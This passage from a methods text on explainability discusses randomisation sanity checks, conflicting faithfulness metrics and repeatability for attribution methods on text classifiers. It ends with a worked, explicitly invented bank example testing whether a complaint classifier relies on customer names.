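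The test gives some support for using ranks over many examples to find globally important features. But it treated all ten relevant features as equally important, so it can't show whether the methods would put them in the right order. Koenen and Wright also computed accuracy for each row and then averaged it, whereas a global token-importance score first combines the rows into one list.

They conclude that methods disagree mainly because of different reference inputs. That may be true of their tabular data, which had no correlated features or interactions. Words in real texts are correlated and do interact, so the conclusion may not hold for text classifiers.

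### Randomising the model

A randomisation test would immediately expose the method described earlier that scores words by their number of letters. Its scores are perfectly repeatable but explain nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two versions of the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and applied them to image classifiers.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaces the model's weights with random numbers, starting with the top layer and working down, and recomputes the scores. If the scores hardly change, they depend little on what the model learned. The second shuffles the training labels, trains a new model until it has memorised at least 95% of the shuffled labels, and compares its scores with those of the original model. The second test also suits an SVM, which has no layers to randomise.

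Plain gradients changed a lot in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Its pictures looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any trained model.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the rank correlation of their absolute values stayed high. Both methods multiply by the input, so large inputs still get large scores when the weights are random.

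Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by such results. Pure noise gets an excellent score because two sets of random numbers are unrelated whatever happens to the model, so the test favours noisy methods.

They also object that randomising the top layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers ignore part of an input, no layer above can use it, so a faithful method should give that part a low score both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, even the outputs stayed correlated after the researchers randomised a layer. Zafar and colleagues' test comparing trained and untrained text classifiers has the same weakness, because they randomised only the layers above the encoder.

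Binder and colleagues also found that LRP and guided backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly beat several gradient methods in tests that covered parts of the image. Some of these researchers had helped to invent LRP, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on that. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the choice of task can distort the results of the randomisation test, and that guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed to avoid this.

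Researchers still run the test but rely on it less. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary check and cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows that the result can depend heavily on the similarity measure. After the researchers randomised an image model, one explanation method's scores had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which suggests a clear failure, but the overlap of the top 10% was 0.109, about what chance would give.

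For a text classifier, an analyst can deal with the noise problem by also checking repeatability. A useful method should give similar scores on two samples of text for the trained model, which noise would not do. It should also give very different scores once the weights are random, which rules out a method that just counts letters. It is best to randomise every layer, including any that produce word vectors, and to average the result over several random models. Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task.

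### When the tests disagree

Measures of faithfulness can conflict. *DocXEval* ranked its 13 methods with each of several measures and computed Spearman's coefficient between the rankings. Five measures, including the area over the deletion curve, agreed strongly with each other. A sixth, Sensitivity-N, which removes random sets of words, had coefficients of about 0.5 to 0.65 with those five. Two more, Monotonicity and Infidelity, were unrelated to the rest.

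Monotonicity and infidelity were poor measures in this setting. Monotonicity is 1 if the output changes steadily in one direction as words are removed or restored, and 0 otherwise. A little noise breaks the pattern, so nearly every method got 0. Infidelity gave almost the same value to every method except the two based on attention. Before using a measure to choose between methods, an analyst should check that its values differ between them.

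The agreement among the other five tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all alter the input in much the same way. Campbell and Fiske's distinction between similar and unlike methods also applies to tests. Sun and colleagues' language-model results show that a deletion test and a test with a planted answer are more informative together than five kinds of deletion test.

### From correlations to a decision

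No fixed cutoff separates high correlations from low ones. When repeatability is above about 0.9, noise has little effect on the comparison. Repeatability limits how high the agreement between methods can be, so an agreement of 0.65 is low if the limit is 0.93 but close to the maximum if the limit is 0.70.

| Repeatability | Agreement | Likely reading | Next test | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
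| High | High | The methods share a signal, or share an error | Deletion on new text with matched random words, then randomisation | Words near the top of both lists, as influential if they pass |
| High | Low | The methods measure different things or explain different models | Use one model and one output for both, then plant a known answer | Both lists, each with the question it answers, but no combined ranking |
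| Low | Low | Noise hides whatever agreement there is | Score more text or take more random samples, then recompute both correlations | No ranking yet, only that the scores are too unstable |

If only one list has low repeatability, the analyst should fix that list before comparing it with the other. High agreement with low repeatability is a warning sign that the two methods' errors are related. For example, if both methods have a repeatability of 0.4, unrelated errors would limit their agreement to 0.4, so if they agree at 0.8 on the same texts, their errors must be related.

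### Does the model rely on customers' names?

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to mark complaints as urgent, and a validator has to find out whether the network relies on customers' names. Token removal and sensitivity analysis each give importance scores for 5,000 words, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.35. Repeatability is 0.95 for token removal and 0.90 for sensitivity analysis. All the figures for the bank are invented.

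The noise ceiling is 0.92, and correcting for noise raises the correlation only to 0.38. This is the second row of the table, but we can learn almost nothing about names from a correlation over the whole vocabulary. Methods can conflict badly over a name. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, where BERT classified a film-review sentence, "eastwood" got the highest score with gradient size, the lowest with LIME and with gradient times input, and a middling one with Integrated Gradients.

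A better starting point is a question with a measurable answer, such as how much the output changes when the customer has a different name. The validator takes 2,000 new complaints that contain a name and swaps each name for another customer's. Unlike deletion, this leaves a normal sentence. Six complaints (0.3%) change label, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 0.7%. When the validator swaps street names in the same complaints instead, five change label. By this measure, customers' names affect the label about as little as street names do.

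A consistent bias may change only a few labels, so the validator also replaces typical men's names with typical women's names and averages the signed changes in probability. If the average is 0.02 and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.002. An average about ten standard errors from zero is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the bank should investigate it even if few labels change.

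Individual names need another check. One customer may appear in only 12 complaints, all of them urgent. The validator can insert that customer's name into 500 complaints from other people to estimate its effect precisely despite its rarity. If the name raises the probability of "urgent" by 0.30 on average and other names raise it by 0.01, the model has learned to associate that customer's name with urgency.

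The validator can do all of this without choosing between the two lists. If the bank wants to use one of them to monitor future versions, the validator can train a copy of the model on data in which an invented name always appears with urgent complaints, confirm that the copy has learned the rule, and see where each method ranks the name. Repeating the test with names that appear with urgent complaints only 80% or 60% of the time would show how weak a link each method can detect. These copies are useful for testing the methods, but they don't provide evidence about the bank's own model.

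The validator can then report the results of the swaps, name the one customer whose name affects the model's output, and state that the two lists disagree and were not used to reach the finding. If the bank replaces all names with a placeholder and retrains the model, the validator should still check for misspelt names and nicknames that the replacement missed.
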